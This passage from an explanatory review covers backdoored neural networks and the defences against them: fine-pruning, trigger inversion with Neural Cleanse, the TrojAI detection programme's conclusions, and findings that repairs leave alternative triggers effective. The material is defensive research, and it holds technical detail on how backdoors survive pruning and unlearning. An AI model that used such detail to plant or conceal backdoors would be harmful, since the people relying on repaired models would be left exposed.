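With both steps, clean accuracy rose on traffic signs and fell by at most 0.2 percentage points on the other tasks. The traffic-sign attack was harder to stop because any wrong label counted as a success.

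Fine-tuning alone can fail because clean examples don't activate the backdoor's units, so training tends to leave them unchanged. Pruning alone can fail if the attacker trains the backdoor into units that the network also needs for clean inputs, leaving other units idle as decoys. In one such attack on spoken digits, pruning had to lower clean accuracy by 55% to reduce the attack's success rate to 13%. Fine-tuning does change the shared units, because clean examples activate them, and combining it with pruning reduced the success rate to 0%.

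Fine-pruning makes no assumption about where the trigger appears, because removing a unit removes a filter's entire feature map, which covers every part of the image. It does assume that the network has units it doesn't need. Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly reduced the accuracy of their traffic-sign network, and in the tests on FAB it also harmed transcription of clean audio.

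### The TrojAI programme's conclusions

The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity supported the work of Karra and colleagues and ran a larger programme, also called TrojAI, in which research teams competed to detect backdoored models. The competitions began with image classification in 2020 and later included object detection, language models and other tasks. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches to detection.

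Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running any inputs, so it requires no assumption about where a trigger would appear. It is fast and works best on small models, when the user has reference sets for comparison. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the weights is too small to stand out.

The second approach, trigger inversion, reconstructs a trigger from the model, as Neural Cleanse does. Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitions, especially as the models grew larger, although it needs much more computation. The poor result on the digit networks in 2020 therefore does not show that trigger recovery fails in general.

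Models can acquire similar weaknesses without an attacker, which makes detection harder. If most training photographs of cows have a grassy background, for example, a network may learn to associate grass with cows. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and warn that attackers may be able to exploit them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on natural backdoors and found that it could not distinguish sets containing triggered images from clean sets.

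The programme also worked on repairing models. Its methods reduced the threat but could not guarantee that a model was clean. Reese and colleagues conclude that how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model remains unsolved.

### Why unlearning one trigger may not be enough

Once Neural Cleanse has recovered a trigger, the user can train the network to ignore it. Wang and colleagues usually took 10% of the original training data, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of those images without changing their labels, and trained for one epoch. This reduced the planted trigger's success rate to at most 6.7% on all six networks. Training on clean images alone left the rate above 93% on the four networks whose triggers were white squares.

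Trigger position also affects these defences. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network to respond to nine identical white squares, one in each corner, one on each edge and one in the centre. One round of recovering a trigger and unlearning it worked against only one of the nine. After three rounds, each of the nine succeeded less than 5% of the time.

A recovered trigger can also differ greatly from the planted one. In one network from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, the planted trigger had a mask size of 3,481, but the search found a trigger of size 311 in a different part of the image. When Wang and colleagues used the recovered trigger to decide which units to prune, its success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. Unlearning reduced the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7% on the same network.

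*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) explains why one backdoor can have several triggers. An image classifier condenses pixel values into a much shorter list of features before choosing a label. On CIFAR-10, the paper's networks reduced 3,072 values to 512 features. Many different changes to the pixels can therefore produce a similar change in the features.

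To measure the change that the planted trigger causes, they compute

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

where μ_trig and μ_clean are the average features of images with and without the trigger. In a test with a corner patch, they left the pixels alone and moved the features of 100 clean images along d. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance that the trigger would have moved them, and to nearly 100% after the full distance.

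They then searched for other changes to the pixels that have the same effect. For each image, the search maximises

−ℓ(f(x), y_t) + β φ(x) · d

where φ(x) is the image's list of features and β determines how much the direction d counts. A limit on the change to each pixel value keeps the altered image close to the original.

The table shows the results of two repair methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. NAD fine-tunes the network to match a clean network's attention patterns, and BAN fine-tunes it while disturbing its neurons. "Planted" is the success rate of the attacker's trigger, and "alternative" is the success rate of the triggers found by the search.

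| Planted trigger | BAN, planted | BAN, alternative | NAD, planted | NAD, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended overlay | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Computed for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

By this measure, the planted triggers would succeed about 10% of the time on a network without a backdoor, so most of the repairs appeared complete when judged by the planted trigger alone. Unlearning the exact planted trigger had a similar result, except when the trigger was computed for each image. Unlearning the alternative triggers did not solve the problem either. After this was done to the network with the corner patch, a new search found a trigger that succeeded on 97.2% of images.

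These results don't establish that the original backdoor was still responsible. The search computes a separate change for each image, and small changes of this kind can also mislead clean networks. Abad and colleagues do not report the same search on a network that never had a backdoor, so some of the search's success may have come from this ordinary weakness. On the backdoored network with the corner patch, a standard search that ignored d succeeded 98.2% of the time. They found that the triggers from their own search followed d more closely, but that search favours triggers that follow d.

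Neural Cleanse gave stronger evidence in 2019 that an attacker could use a second trigger in practice. It found a smaller trigger, a single fixed pattern that worked on nearly every image. Abad and colleagues leave the search for fixed alternatives to future work. They argue that alternative triggers can help a user looking for a backdoor, since finding any one of them reveals it. A user repairing the network, however, has to make sure that none of them still works.
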